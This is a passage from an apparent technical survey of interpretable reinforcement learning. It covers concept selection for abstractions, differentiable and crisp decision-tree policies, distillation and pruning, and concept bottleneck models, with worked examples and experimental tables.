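|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

The second policy makes a mistake in state 1. The agent earns the full reward there and should stay, but it moves to state 2, where it earns nothing. An agent that starts in state 4 passes through state 1 and loses reward for the same reason.

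In this example, the abstraction error ε ranks the two concepts correctly. States 1 and 3 have identical action values, as do states 2 and 4, so ε is 0 for parity. The other concept merges states 1 and 2, where staying is worth 10 and 8.1, so ε is 1.9. The bound on the loss is then 380, while the largest actual loss is 0.9, so ε does not help predict how much reward a policy will lose here.

### Decision-Relevant Selection

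The algorithm that Raman and colleagues propose, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), picks k concepts from a larger list of yes-or-no candidates. It is an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. One unknown per concept, xⱼ, is 1 if the program selects concept j. One unknown per pair of states, Y(s, s′), is 1 if the program counts the pair as separated. The program minimizes the total Q-distance of the pairs that remain merged,

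Σ D(s, s′) · (1 − Y(s, s′)),

under four conditions:

- It selects at most k concepts.
- A pair counts as separated only if at least one selected concept differs between the two states.
- A pair may count as separated only if all pairs with a larger Q-distance do too.
- Among the pairs that need different actions, at least a fraction ρ must be separated.

In the four-state loop with k = 1, parity leaves the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 merged, at a total cost of 0. "Divisible by three" leaves 1–2, 1–4 and 2–4 merged, at a cost of 1.9 + 1.9 + 0 = 3.8, so the program picks parity.

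The third condition is there because the program minimizes a sum, while ε is a maximum. Suppose one concept separates a single pair with a Q-distance of 10, and another separates twenty pairs with a Q-distance of 1 each. Minimizing the sum selects the second concept, which leaves ε at 10. Raman and colleagues prove that with the third condition in place and ρ = 0, the program finds the smallest ε that any k concepts can achieve. In their experiments, however, they dropped the third condition as too strict and set ρ to 0.75, so the theorem does not cover the version they tested. When they restored the condition, the reward in CartPole fell.

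No known algorithm can find the best concepts quickly in every case. Raman and colleagues show this by a reduction from a known NP-hard problem, which is like choosing sites for k radio masts to reach as many people as possible. In the reduction, each town becomes two states in which opposite actions earn a reward equal to the town's population. Each mast becomes a concept that separates a town's two states if the mast reaches that town. If no selected concept separates the two states, the policy can be right in only one of them and earns half the reward on average. The best k concepts therefore correspond to the best k masts. The problem remains NP-hard even if all the action values are known and the concept predictors make no mistakes.

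Trying every subset is also infeasible. For Pong, Raman and colleagues select a quarter of 228 candidate concepts, which allows more than 10⁵⁴ subsets. DRS still finished in under ten minutes in all their environments, because the agent encounters only a small fraction of the conceivable combinations of concept values. In 200,000 steps of Pong, they saw 1,951 different combinations.

#### The need for a trained policy

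Computing the Q-distances requires action values, which come from a policy that already plays well. Raman and colleagues first train an ordinary neural-network policy without concepts, record its behavior, and train a second network to estimate its action values. Like VIPER, DRS turns an unreadable solution into a readable one, so it can't help with a task that nobody has solved yet. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) points out the same difficulty for state abstraction in general, since the loss depends on optimal values that are unknown in advance. Its algorithm splits and merges groups of states while the agent is still learning.

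The action-value estimates need not be exact. If each is off by at most δ, the ε of the selected concepts is at most 4δ above the lowest achievable. In the grid world MiniGrid, DRS led to the best possible reward even when the original policy had trained for only 100,000 steps.

### Imperfect concept predictors

So far, every concept value has been correct. When a concept predictor reads the values from images, two states that differ in a concept may come out the same. Raman and colleagues assume that the predictor for concept j is right with probability δⱼ and that its errors are independent. The predicted values for two such states still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

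δⱼ² + (1 − δⱼ)².

For a predictor with 95 percent accuracy this is 0.905, and for one with 85 percent accuracy it is 0.745. If two concepts with 85 percent accuracy both distinguish the states, the chance that at least one of them still does so is 1 − 0.255², or about 0.935. A variant of the algorithm, DRS-log, replaces the yes-or-no separation of each pair with such a probability (the name comes from a logarithm that makes the product easier to optimize). It can therefore select a reliable concept over a more informative one, or select two concepts that distinguish the same states in case one is mispredicted.

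Independence is a strong assumption. A predictor that mistakes red lamps for balls will do so whenever one is in view. Raman and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose where the errors fall, no selection of concepts is safe. The adversary takes the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flips every concept on which they differ. The two states then look identical, which makes ε as large as it can be. This can happen even when every predictor is nearly perfect, because each one is wrong in only one state.

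In the four-state loop, if the parity predictor misreads only state 1 as even, states 1, 2 and 4 look alike and only state 3 stands out. "Divisible by three" produces the same grouping, and the average value drops from 9.5 to 9.07. This drop is modest. The lemma, however, is about ε, which counts a rare state as much as a common one, so an error in a state the agent hardly ever visits can push ε to its maximum while barely reducing the policy's value.

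### Experiments

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in five environments: CartPole, MiniGrid, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and Glucose, a simulator in which the agent chooses insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The candidate concepts are thresholds on named variables, such as "ball velocity below −1". CartPole has 12 candidates and MiniGrid has 44. They compared DRS with three simpler methods, and in the main comparison each method selects a quarter of the candidates. Random picks concepts by chance. Variance favors concepts that are "yes" about as often as "no". Greedy favors concepts for which the action values vary little among the "yes" states and little among the "no" states.

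| Environment | Lead of DRS over the best alternative, correct concept values | Lead after correcting half of the predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | none (DRS did poorly) | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Glucose | 44% | not tested |

These percentages compare rewards on a scale from 0 to 100, so they depend on which reward is set to 0. For Glucose, Raman and colleagues set the ends of the scale based on how all the policies performed. When concept values were predicted from images, DRS and DRS-log were at least 58 percent ahead in CartPole and at or near the best result in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing.

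In MiniGrid, DRS did better because it consistently selected concepts for the direction the agent is facing, on average three of the four available, while Variance and Greedy left them out. Without this information, a policy can't determine whether the agent should turn or go forward.

Selecting concepts well did not always produce good policies. In CartPole, the score reached 77 out of 100 with three concepts and predictors that were 95 percent accurate. It never exceeded 38 with two concepts, or 43 with 85 percent accuracy. The tree policies that König and colleagues examined came close to the maximum in CartPole, but they could place their own thresholds on the exact position, speed and angle. The thresholds in the DRS experiments were fixed in advance, which probably explains part of the gap.

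The policies in these experiments were also small neural networks, not trees. A tree that uses the same yes-or-no values cannot do better than the best network, and it may do worse if it has to stay small. The predictors passed on raw numerical scores without rounding them to yes or no. Such a score can carry information beyond whether the concept applies, which is known as leakage. A network might use this information to distinguish states that the theory treats as merged, so the results with predicted values are not a clean test of the theory.

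#### Recovering hand-picked concepts

The evidence that DRS recovers hand-picked concept sets comes from classifying bird images rather than an agent's decisions. The dataset has 312 attributes, and most earlier work uses the same hand-picked 112. When set to select 112, DRS selected exactly those, and with 80 it came within 0.6 percent of the accuracy of the full hand-picked set. But Variance, a much simpler method that doesn't use the species labels, also selected exactly those 112, so the result gives no reason to prefer DRS. Because identifying a bird is a single decision, the experiment also can't test whether DRS accounts for long-term consequences.

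#### Correcting concepts at test time

In the correction experiments, Raman and colleagues deliberately used weaker predictors, then replaced a random half of the concept values with the true ones. DRS had the highest reward both before and after correction, so the leads in the table are not gains from correction. In CartPole, correcting half of the values raised the DRS policy's reward by 7 percent, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30 percent. DRS-log sometimes did worse after corrections because it had selected concepts to suit the original error rates.

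Raman and colleagues also offer a theorem on corrections, but its result follows largely from its assumptions. The theorem assumes that a smaller ε always means a higher reward when all values are correct, and that the ranking of two concept sets does not change with the accuracy of the predictors. These assumptions imply that the set with the smaller ε still earns at least as much after corrections, but not that it gains more from them, although they describe the result that way.

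Studies of image classifiers give separate evidence that corrections work better when no important concept is missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) found that corrections did not help several bird classifiers with leakage when the concept set was incomplete. With all 112 attributes, corrections helped all of them, though some only slightly. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) built 80 sets of 50 bird attributes and found that incompleteness was associated with corrections that made predictions worse. The harm was greatest in models whose training had not prepared them for corrections.

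A missing concept is hard to make up for. *Measuring What Matters* tested classifiers on images of robots without giving them a concept for foot shape. Three of the designs can pass information from the image around the listed concepts, so they could in principle have recovered the foot shape. Even with every listed concept corrected, none of them beat an ordinary network. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) adds unnamed variables to fill the gap and updates them whenever a person corrects a related concept. This improved accuracy, but a reader can't tell what the unnamed variables stand for.

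### What the theory leaves out

The abstraction error depends only on the worst pair of states, but some distinctions matter far more than others. *Prism* (2026) measured how much individual concepts matter to an agent that plays Go using unnamed concepts it learned itself. For each concept in turn, the researchers replaced the agent's moves with random ones wherever that concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4 percent of positions, the share of games won fell from 100 to 51.8 percent. For 60 of the others, it fell by less than 5 percentage points or not at all.

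The bound also doesn't account for how much data learning requires. Adding a concept can never increase ε, so it can never loosen the bound, but each added yes-or-no concept can double the number of situations the agent has to learn about. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) study this problem in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and choose between coarser and finer abstractions according to how much data is available.

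The mathematics also doesn't require a concept to be understandable. "The best action here is to turn left" is a yes-or-no function of the state, and it separates the states that call for a left turn from all the others, but it doesn't explain why the robot turned left. The theory relies on someone having already restricted the candidates to concepts that people understand.

The largest gap is the list of candidate concepts. DRS can only select from this list, and in these experiments people had written it using variables they already knew to be important. In practice, candidates may come from experts or from a language model, and either may miss a concept the policy needs. DRS will not detect the omission, because it begins by merging all states that agree on every candidate. A designer could look for it separately by checking whether any of these merged states have very different action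 values. In the four-state loop, if "divisible by three" were the only candidate, the Q-distance of 1.9 between states 1 and 2 would show that a concept was missing, but not which one.

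## Training experiments on trees with ready-made features

After a designer chooses the features, the agent still has to learn which feature each node of the tree tests, where the threshold lies and what each leaf does. In the experiments below, a simulator supplies exact values for features such as a car's speed or a lander's tilt, so any loss of reward comes from the tree or its training, not from errors in predicting concepts from images.

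### Why ordinary gradient descent fails on a crisp tree

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the result, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves it.

Suppose a crisp node brakes a car if the distance to the car ahead is below 20 meters, and the latest batch of experience contains distances of 12, 18, 25 and 40 meters. Moving the threshold to 20.1 meters changes none of the four decisions, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold. Moving it past 25 meters changes one decision, but the change is a jump, which has no gradient. Choosing the feature raises the same problem, because there are no small steps between testing distance and testing speed.

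Ordinary decision trees are instead learned from a fixed dataset. A standard algorithm finds the split that best separates the examples, then repeats this within each part. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, because every change to the policy also changes which states the agent visits. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, note that relearning the whole tree each time the policy improves is inefficient and may never converge.

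### Soft trees

A differentiable decision tree turns each yes-or-no test into a probability. The probability of taking the "yes" branch at a node is

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b))),

where w·x is a weighted sum of all the features, b is a bias that acts as the threshold, and α sets the steepness. Suppose a node has the weights (0.2, 1.5, −0.4) and the bias 0.6, and the input is (0.9, 0.35, 0.1). The weighted sum is 0.665, which exceeds the bias by 0.065. With α = 1, the probability of "yes" is 52 percent. With α = 100, it is 99.8 percent, so a steep node behaves almost like a hard test.

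Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree averages the leaves according to how likely the input is to reach them. For a tree with a root and two further nodes, the action probabilities are

P = L₁·y₁y₂ + L₂·y₁(1 − y₂) + L₃·(1 − y₁)y₃ + L₄·(1 − y₁)(1 − y₃),

where L₁ to L₄ are the probabilities stored at the leaves. A small change to any weight now changes P a little, so an algorithm such as PPO can train the whole tree at once. The price is readability. Every feature can influence every node, and every leaf contributes to every decision, so there is no single path to follow.

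Silva and colleagues also examined which kind of training suits soft trees. Q-learning trains a model to predict the value of each action, while policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the action probabilities directly. They compared the two on a chain of four states where the best threshold is 2.5, with the leaves already set to their correct values. Under Q-learning, the updates cancel out at five thresholds, only one of which is correct, so training can get stuck at a wrong one. Under the policy gradient, they cancel out only at about 2.465. Silva and colleagues used PPO in their experiments because of this result, although the example is very small.

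### What hardening changes

Silva and colleagues harden the soft tree after training to make it readable. Each node keeps only the feature with the largest weight, each test becomes a strict yes or no, and each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

In the example node, this flips the branch. All three weights together give +0.065, but the largest weight alone gives 1.5 × 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.075. The crisp test checks whether the second feature is above 0.4, and 0.35 is not. Training with a steeper node would not have prevented this, because at α = 100 the soft node gives "yes" almost every time and the crisp node still gives "no".

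Hardening can change the action even if every node uses a single feature. Suppose a soft node sends an input left with probability 0.6. The left leaf gives "brake" a probability of 0.55 and "coast" 0.45, while the right leaf gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The soft tree coasts with probability 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.63, but the crisp tree goes left and brakes.

Silva and colleagues measured the effect in four environments. The table gives the average reward of the best soft tree, the same tree after hardening, the best neural network, and an ordinary tree fitted to the best model's recorded decisions.

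| Environment (leaves of the best soft tree) | Soft tree | After hardening | Network | Tree fitted to recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (2) | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander (32) | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking (32) | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle (8) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

Hardening barely changed performance in cart-pole, but in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, it eliminated all of the agent's positive reward. Silva and colleagues also trained rule lists, trees in which every "yes" leads straight to a leaf. In the StarCraft battle, the soft rule list had the best score, 11.3, and hardening cut it to 0.7.

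The table also supports the claim that soft trees match networks, but only weak ones. In Lunar Lander, a score of 200 counts as a successful landing, and neither model reached half of that. The best network Silva and colleagues found for this task had no hidden layers. The result for wildfire tracking is more impressive, since the hardened tree clearly beat the network. Under the tree's policy, the drone never flies south or east, because the fires in the simulator always spread to the northwest. Anyone reading the tree can see this and conclude that the drone would be useless if a fire spread the other way.

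### Trees that are crisp while they learn

The interpretable control tree acts as a crisp tree while it learns, so there is no gap between training and use. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) introduced the design for continuous actions, such as steering angles, in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe it more fully and report more experiments in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*.

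Each node stores a weight for every feature but uses only one of them at a time:

1. A softmax turns the absolute weights into shares that add up to 1. It does this by raising e to the power of each weight and dividing by the total. For the example node, the shares are 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21.
2. The node replaces the largest share with 1 and the others with 0. It now computes only 1.5 × 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.075.
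3. Because the result is negative, the node takes the "no" branch with certainty.

Steps 2 and 3 are jumps, so their true gradient is zero or undefined. The design gets around this with a straight-through gradient. The agent acts on the hard values, but the program calculates the gradient as if the soft values had produced the action. In code, this takes one line:

output = hard + soft − copy of soft,

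where the program treats the hard value and the copy as constants. The two soft terms cancel, so the output equals the hard value, but a gradient still flows through the first soft term. The weights of the two unused features therefore also receive updates. If one of them overtakes 1.5, the node switches to that feature.

A straight-through gradient is not the real gradient of the crisp tree, so following it is not guaranteed to improve the policy, and the case for using it rests on experiments. Paleja and colleagues compared it with a popular alternative, Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the weights before the softmax so that a node sometimes tests other features. In Lunar Lander, with two features in each leaf formula, the plain version scored 258.4. The noisy version scored 161.7, and only 62.3 after conversion to a fixed crisp tree, so the noise brought back the gap between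 the trained policy and the readable one that the design was meant to remove. In a lane-keeping task, the plain version scored 458.5 and both noisy versions scored below −500.

#### Short formulas at the leaves

Leaves with a single fixed action are poorly suited to continuous control, because a tree with 16 of them can produce only 16 steering angles. Paleja and colleagues instead put a linear formula at each leaf and limit it to a chosen number of features, which the leaf selects the same way a node selects its feature. The agent explores during training by adding random variation to the formula's output, and afterwards uses the output unchanged.

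One path through a Lunar Lander tree with eight leaves applies when the left leg is not touching the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. It sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5.

The formulas improved results more than extra leaves did. A tree with 32 leaves and fixed actions reached 192.4 in Lunar Lander. With eight leaves, the average was 190.1 for formulas with one feature, 258.4 with two, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all eight. But the smaller tree has more complicated leaves, because a formula with eight terms for each of two engines is much harder to read than a fixed action.

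#### The version for discrete actions

The same design can choose among a few discrete actions if each leaf has one linear score per action. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The agent samples an action from these probabilities during training and takes the action with the highest score afterwards.

Suppose a leaf of the invented robot's tree uses the ball's sideways offset d, which is negative if the ball is on the left. The scores are −1.5d for turning left, 1.5d for turning right and 0.5 for moving forward. At d = −1 they are 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which give rounded probabilities of 71, 4 and 26 percent. By these formulas, the robot turns left when d is below −1/3, turns right when d is above 1/3, and otherwise moves forward.

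This leaf therefore contains two thresholds that the tree doesn't show. A reader can work them out when there is only one feature, but if each score uses different features, the boundaries between the actions run diagonally. The leaf's box then no longer has a single action, which also complicates the proofs described earlier. If the scores are constants, the leaf always takes the same action, as in an ordinary crisp tree.

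### How control trees compare with networks

Paleja and colleagues ran experiments in six environments, with five training runs each. They trained all the gradient-based models with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. Inverted Pendulum is another pole-balancing task. In the ring and figure-8 tasks, the agent drives one car and tries to keep the simulated traffic around it flowing smoothly.

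The table shows a soft tree with linear leaves, the same tree hardened after training, a control tree with two features per formula, the largest network, and a tree that imitates that network through DAgger.

| Environment | Soft tree | Hardened afterwards | Control tree (leaves; parameters) | DAgger tree (leaves) | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 84 | 1,000 (4; 29) | 777 (32) | 1,000 |
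| Lunar Lander | 289 | −127 | 258 (8; 101) | 185 (32) | 299 |
| Lane Keeping | 470 | −39,826 | 459 (16; 125) | 395 (16) | 478 |
| Single-lane ring | 120 | 98 | 122 (16; 125) | 122 (16) | 122 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,244 | 640 | 1,280 (16; 205) | 1,249 (31) | 1,012 |
| Figure-8 | 1,011 | 246 | 1,089 (16; 125) | 1,114 (16) | 1,104 |

Hardening the trees after training reduced the reward in every task, often severely. In most tasks, the control trees came close to the largest network, which had 67,000 to 83,000 parameters, while using only a few hundredths to a few tenths of a percent as many. In Lunar Lander they fell 13 percent short, but a control tree that used all the features in its formulas caught up.

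Paleja and colleagues report that their trees outperform networks by up to 33 percent. This figure comes from the multi-lane ring and matches the tree's lead over the average of three network sizes. The best of the three, with 3,266 parameters, scored 1,239.5, about 3 percent behind the tree. The largest network did worse and varied widely between runs, so the 33 percent gap partly reflects networks that trained badly.

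They also built a simulation of a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, with 19 features, including the distance and speed of the surrounding cars. A tree with four leaves and 49 parameters earned 911, compared with 897 for a network with 71,426 parameters. But a network with 46 parameters earned 907. Trees were therefore not the only small policies that did well, though nobody could read even the small network as a list of rules.

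The number of unsafe lane changes on this highway varied a lot from tree to tree. The four-leaf tree with two features per formula made none in ten episodes, while the four-leaf tree with one feature per formula made 30. A network with 862 parameters also made none, but ten episodes are too few to call any of these policies safe.

### Training without a gradient through the tree

A different approach leaves the tree crisp and uses the gradient only to decide what the next tree should do. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO). It starts from a single leaf in which all actions are equally likely and repeats the following loop up to 1,500 times:

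1. The agent acts for 10,000 steps with the current tree.
2. A neural network estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected. This network helps only with training and is not part of the finished policy.
3. For each visited state, the program computes new target probabilities, softmax(log π + η∇L). Here π is the current probability of each action, ∇L is the gradient of the policy objective with respect to the logarithms of these probabilities, and η is the step size.
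4. The standard tree-fitting algorithm builds a new tree that predicts these targets. The new tree replaces the old one only if it improves the objective.

If the old tree gave two actions 50 percent each and one of them turned out better than expected, the targets for that state might be 73 and 27 percent. The program fits all the thresholds afresh in every round, so it never has to differentiate them. But each new tree is fitted only to the latest batch, so the batches must be large. Every ten rounds, the program tests a version of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and it returns the best of these versions at the end.

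Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER in 17 environments, with at most 16 leaves and three training runs per method. VIPER's teacher here is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. Here are seven of the results:

| Environment | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPoleSwingup | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
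| Pendulum (two actions) | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| FrozenLake 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Navigation3D | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tiger vs. antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

VIPER had the higher average in ten of the 17 environments and DTPO in seven. These results depend largely on the underlying algorithm. VIPER imitates a DQN, so it had no good policy to copy where the DQN failed, as in Navigation3D. In the large FrozenLake maze, where the only reward comes at the end, PPO failed and DTPO mostly failed too.

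SYMPOL (ICLR 2025) combines PPO with a straight-through gradient and also trains hard trees with one feature per node.

#### Searching for the best tree

If a problem has a finite list of states and the designer knows every transition probability, a program can search for a good tree directly. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, argue that this avoids a basic weakness of training a tree to imitate a neural network. Suppose the network crosses a frozen lake by a winding shortcut. A tree with four leaves can't copy the shortcut, and trying may use up its few tests on the wrong states. A longer path along the edge may need only two tests and earn nearly the same reward, but imitation never evaluates that path.

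SPOT alternates between two steps. It first computes the value of every state under the current tree and how often the agent visits that state. It then looks for the tree T that maximizes

Σ Φ(s) · Q(s, T(s)),

where Φ(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s and Q is the action value under the old tree. The second step is a mixed-integer program, in which only some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. In each round, the program changes only a random selection of the tree's parameters and leaves the rest alone.

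An earlier exact method put the dynamics and the tree into one huge program. Xiong and colleagues report that it handled roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and trees of depth 5 to 7, and that it took hours to outperform VIPER in tic-tac-toe. SPOT searches only over the choices that define the tree and handles the states separately, which they report makes it about ten times faster than existing methods. Its optimality guarantee applies to each step, not to the final policy. It also requires all transition probabilities to be known, so it can't be used for most of the tasks in the other experiments.

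### Soft nodes that concentrate on one feature

Instead of forcing a node to use one feature, a designer can penalize nodes that spread their weight over many. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, adds such a penalty to the training objective. Let ρⱼ be the share of feature j in a node's total absolute weight, and let d be the number of features. The concentration of the node is

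C = (Σ ρⱼ² − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

The concentration is 0 if all features have equal shares and 1 if one feature has all the weight. The example node above has shares of about 0.10, 0.71 and 0.19, so its concentration is 0.33. The effective number of features, 1/Σρⱼ², is another way to express this, and is 1.8 here.

Yang trained soft trees on CartPole and on a small version of Pac-Man. In the runs reported in detail, the penalty cut the average effective number of features per node from 2.9 to 1.6 in CartPole, which has four features, and from 9.5 to 2.0 in the Pac-Man version, which has 14. The agents succeeded in every final test episode with and without the penalty. But Yang did only two training runs per environment, and both tasks were easy enough for the ordinary soft tree to solve.

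The result is still a soft tree, in which every leaf can affect the action. A reader can see which feature dominates each node but cannot follow a single path to an exact answer. Yang did not test hardening these trees. Hardening remains risky, because the example node's branch flips even though one feature has 71 percent of the weight.

### Distill first, prune later

Distillation avoids the difficulty of training a tree directly, but it often produces large trees. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distill networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then prune them.

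They compare three ways of choosing what to cut. The first limits the depth of the tree. The second removes splits below nodes where nearly all the training examples already have the same action. The third runs the policy, counts the visits to each node, and tries to remove the least visited ones. A rarely visited node may still be crucial, such as one that selects the action to stop a pole from falling, so the program measures the reward after each cut. It rejects the cut if the reward drops too far below the previous tree's or below a fixed minimum. If a group of cuts fails, the program splits the group in half and tries again, so that one essential node does not prevent the removal of all the others. After each round, it merges any two neighboring leaves with the same action, which does not change the policy.

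The third method did best in most environments. In CartPole, it reduced the tree to six leaves without loss. In the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the original tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5. The reward fell to 137.9 with 116 leaves but rose to 206.4 with 32 leaves, which was 78 percent of the network's reward. This apparent recovery may be largely noise, because scores within each set of test episodes had a spread of 91 to 164 points for these two smaller trees.

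Ringer and Tokic record every accepted cut and its effect on the reward, so an engineer can choose how much of the tree to cut. They measure readability only by the number of leaves and acknowledge that this may not match what people find easy to understand.

### Direct training compared with distillation

Neither approach consistently earns more reward. The control trees in the driving experiments appear to do better than the DAgger trees, but they also have formulas at their leaves. When Paleja and colleagues gave the control trees fixed actions, like those of the DAgger trees, each approach earned more reward in three of the six environments. The advantage in the earlier table therefore seems to come more from the formulas than from direct training.

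The distillation method also affects performance. In Inverted Pendulum, a tree trained only on the network's own recorded behavior scored 155 even with 256 leaves, while the DAgger tree scored 777 with 32. This simpler method did slightly better than DAgger in the single-lane ring and worse in the other five tasks. A distilled tree can even outperform the network it imitates. Ringer and Tokic's Lunar Lander tree averaged 233, while the network averaged 149.

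Direct training also doesn't always produce a better small tree. In a separate comparison of tree sizes, Vos and Verwer kept the best of six runs. VIPER did better in Pendulum with 8 and 16 leaves, while DTPO did better with 16 to 128 leaves in CartPoleSwingup, where the pole starts out hanging down and the agent must swing it up before balancing it. At 128 leaves, the two methods were about equal overall. A user who trains only once should expect worse results than these.

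Stability varies in the same way. In CartPole, the standard error over three runs was 121 points for VIPER and 6 for DTPO, probably because the DQN behind VIPER was erratic. In the medium-sized FrozenLake maze, it was 0.04 for VIPER and 0.23 for DTPO. Three runs give only a rough idea of such differences. DTPO was faster, taking at most about two hours per run in most cases, while VIPER took up to eight, but Vos and Verwer say that their VIPER code was not optimized.

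### Whether trees cost reward on harder tasks

Trees fall short of their teachers most clearly on simulated walking and running robots. Ringer and Tokic's tree for the half-cheetah scored 5,023, while its teacher scored 8,898. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the tree scored 1,815 and the teacher 3,917. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah came much closer to its teacher, but that teacher scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's, and a mediocre gait may be easier for a tree to copy than an excellent one.

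Losses are smaller in some classic control tasks. With at most 16 leaves, neither VIPER nor DTPO matched the best network in CartPoleSwingup, Pendulum or Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part arm. Vos and Verwer found that trees needed only 4 leaves to earn nearly the best reward in CartPole, but 64 to 128 in CartPoleSwingup. They say even a swing-up tree with 29 nodes may be too large to understand completely, although they could recognize mirrored rules for the left and right sides of the track.

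In several other results, however, trees did as well as the policies they were compared with, or better. Vos and Verwer report that a tree beat both networks in four of their 17 environments, namely CartPole, the medium-sized FrozenLake maze, a computer-network task and an artificial task called Xor. The lead in each was no larger than about one standard error, so these results are better evidence that the tree equals the networks than that it beats them. Paleja and colleagues found equal or better performance in pole balancing, Lunar Lander and driving. Ringer and Tokic's tree for Swimmer, a snake-like robot, scored 355, exactly the same as its teacher.

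The tasks where trees lost no performance tend to need few outputs or simple rules. In the single-lane ring, the distilled trees, the control tree with fixed actions and the largest network all scored between 120 and 124, so this task barely distinguishes well-trained trees from networks. Swimmer has two motors, while the half-cheetah and Walker2d each have six, which a leaf with fixed actions must set all at once.

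Paleja and colleagues prove that a tree with enough leaves can approximate any continuous policy as closely as desired, but the proof gives no upper bound on the number of leaves needed. Linear formulas at the leaves reduced that number for Lunar Lander and might do the same for the half-cheetah and Walker2d, but Paleja and colleagues did not test the formulas on either robot.

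## Experiments with concepts that people define or label

In the experiments on training trees, a simulator supplied exact values for every feature, but an agent that works from a camera does not receive these values. Traditionally, an engineer lists the variables that should matter, then either writes code to compute them or trains a detector on labeled examples.

Someone who knows the task can often name the important variables before training starts, so the agent doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. Concepts defined in code also have fixed meanings, because training can't change what the code computes. Other researchers can reuse a good list of concepts, too. For example, Ye and colleagues based their seven concepts for Pong on the variables from the VIPER paper.

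Someone has to list the concepts and label the examples, and a list that suits one environment may not suit another. Ye and colleagues note that in a grid world where the key and door move between episodes, a poorly defined concept may work in some layouts and fail in others. They call concept design a separate problem that can strongly affect performance, often for unclear reasons. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts, which describe objects and the relations between them, don't cover the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

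### Training the concepts and the policy together

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained what they call concept policy models. The concept predictor and the part that chooses the action form a single network and learn at the same time. In the notation of Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a dissertation that uses the same design, training minimizes

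L = L_RL + λL_C.

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the policy makes better actions more probable. L_C is the sum of the errors in the concept values, and λ sets the weight of this sum.

Suppose a small change to the network would lower L_RL by 0.02 but raise L_C by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the total falls by 0.01, so training favors the change. With λ = 1, the total rises by 0.08, so training works against it. A larger λ therefore keeps the concept values closer to the labels, even when moving away from them would earn more reward.

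L_C requires the correct concept values at every training step. Zabounidis and colleagues computed them from the agent's observations using a function an expert wrote, while Grupen took them from the game software. Both sources provide the values without manual labelling, but only in a simulator.

#### A game of tag

Zabounidis and colleagues tested their models in a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders try to tag them first. Only the defenders learn. The attackers sweep along the left or right side, or move at random. The defenders observe every robot's position, speed and orientation as numbers, so the experiment used no images.

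The concepts are whether an opponent is within tagging range, which strategy the attackers follow, which opponent to pursue, and the angle and distance to each opponent. One version of the model has a strict bottleneck with all of these concepts. Another leaves out the angles and distances and adds unnamed values that carry further information from the observation to the decision. This version is trained to keep the unnamed values uncorrelated with the concepts.

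| Defenders' win rate | No concepts | All concepts, strict bottleneck | Three concepts plus unnamed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 51% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 55% |
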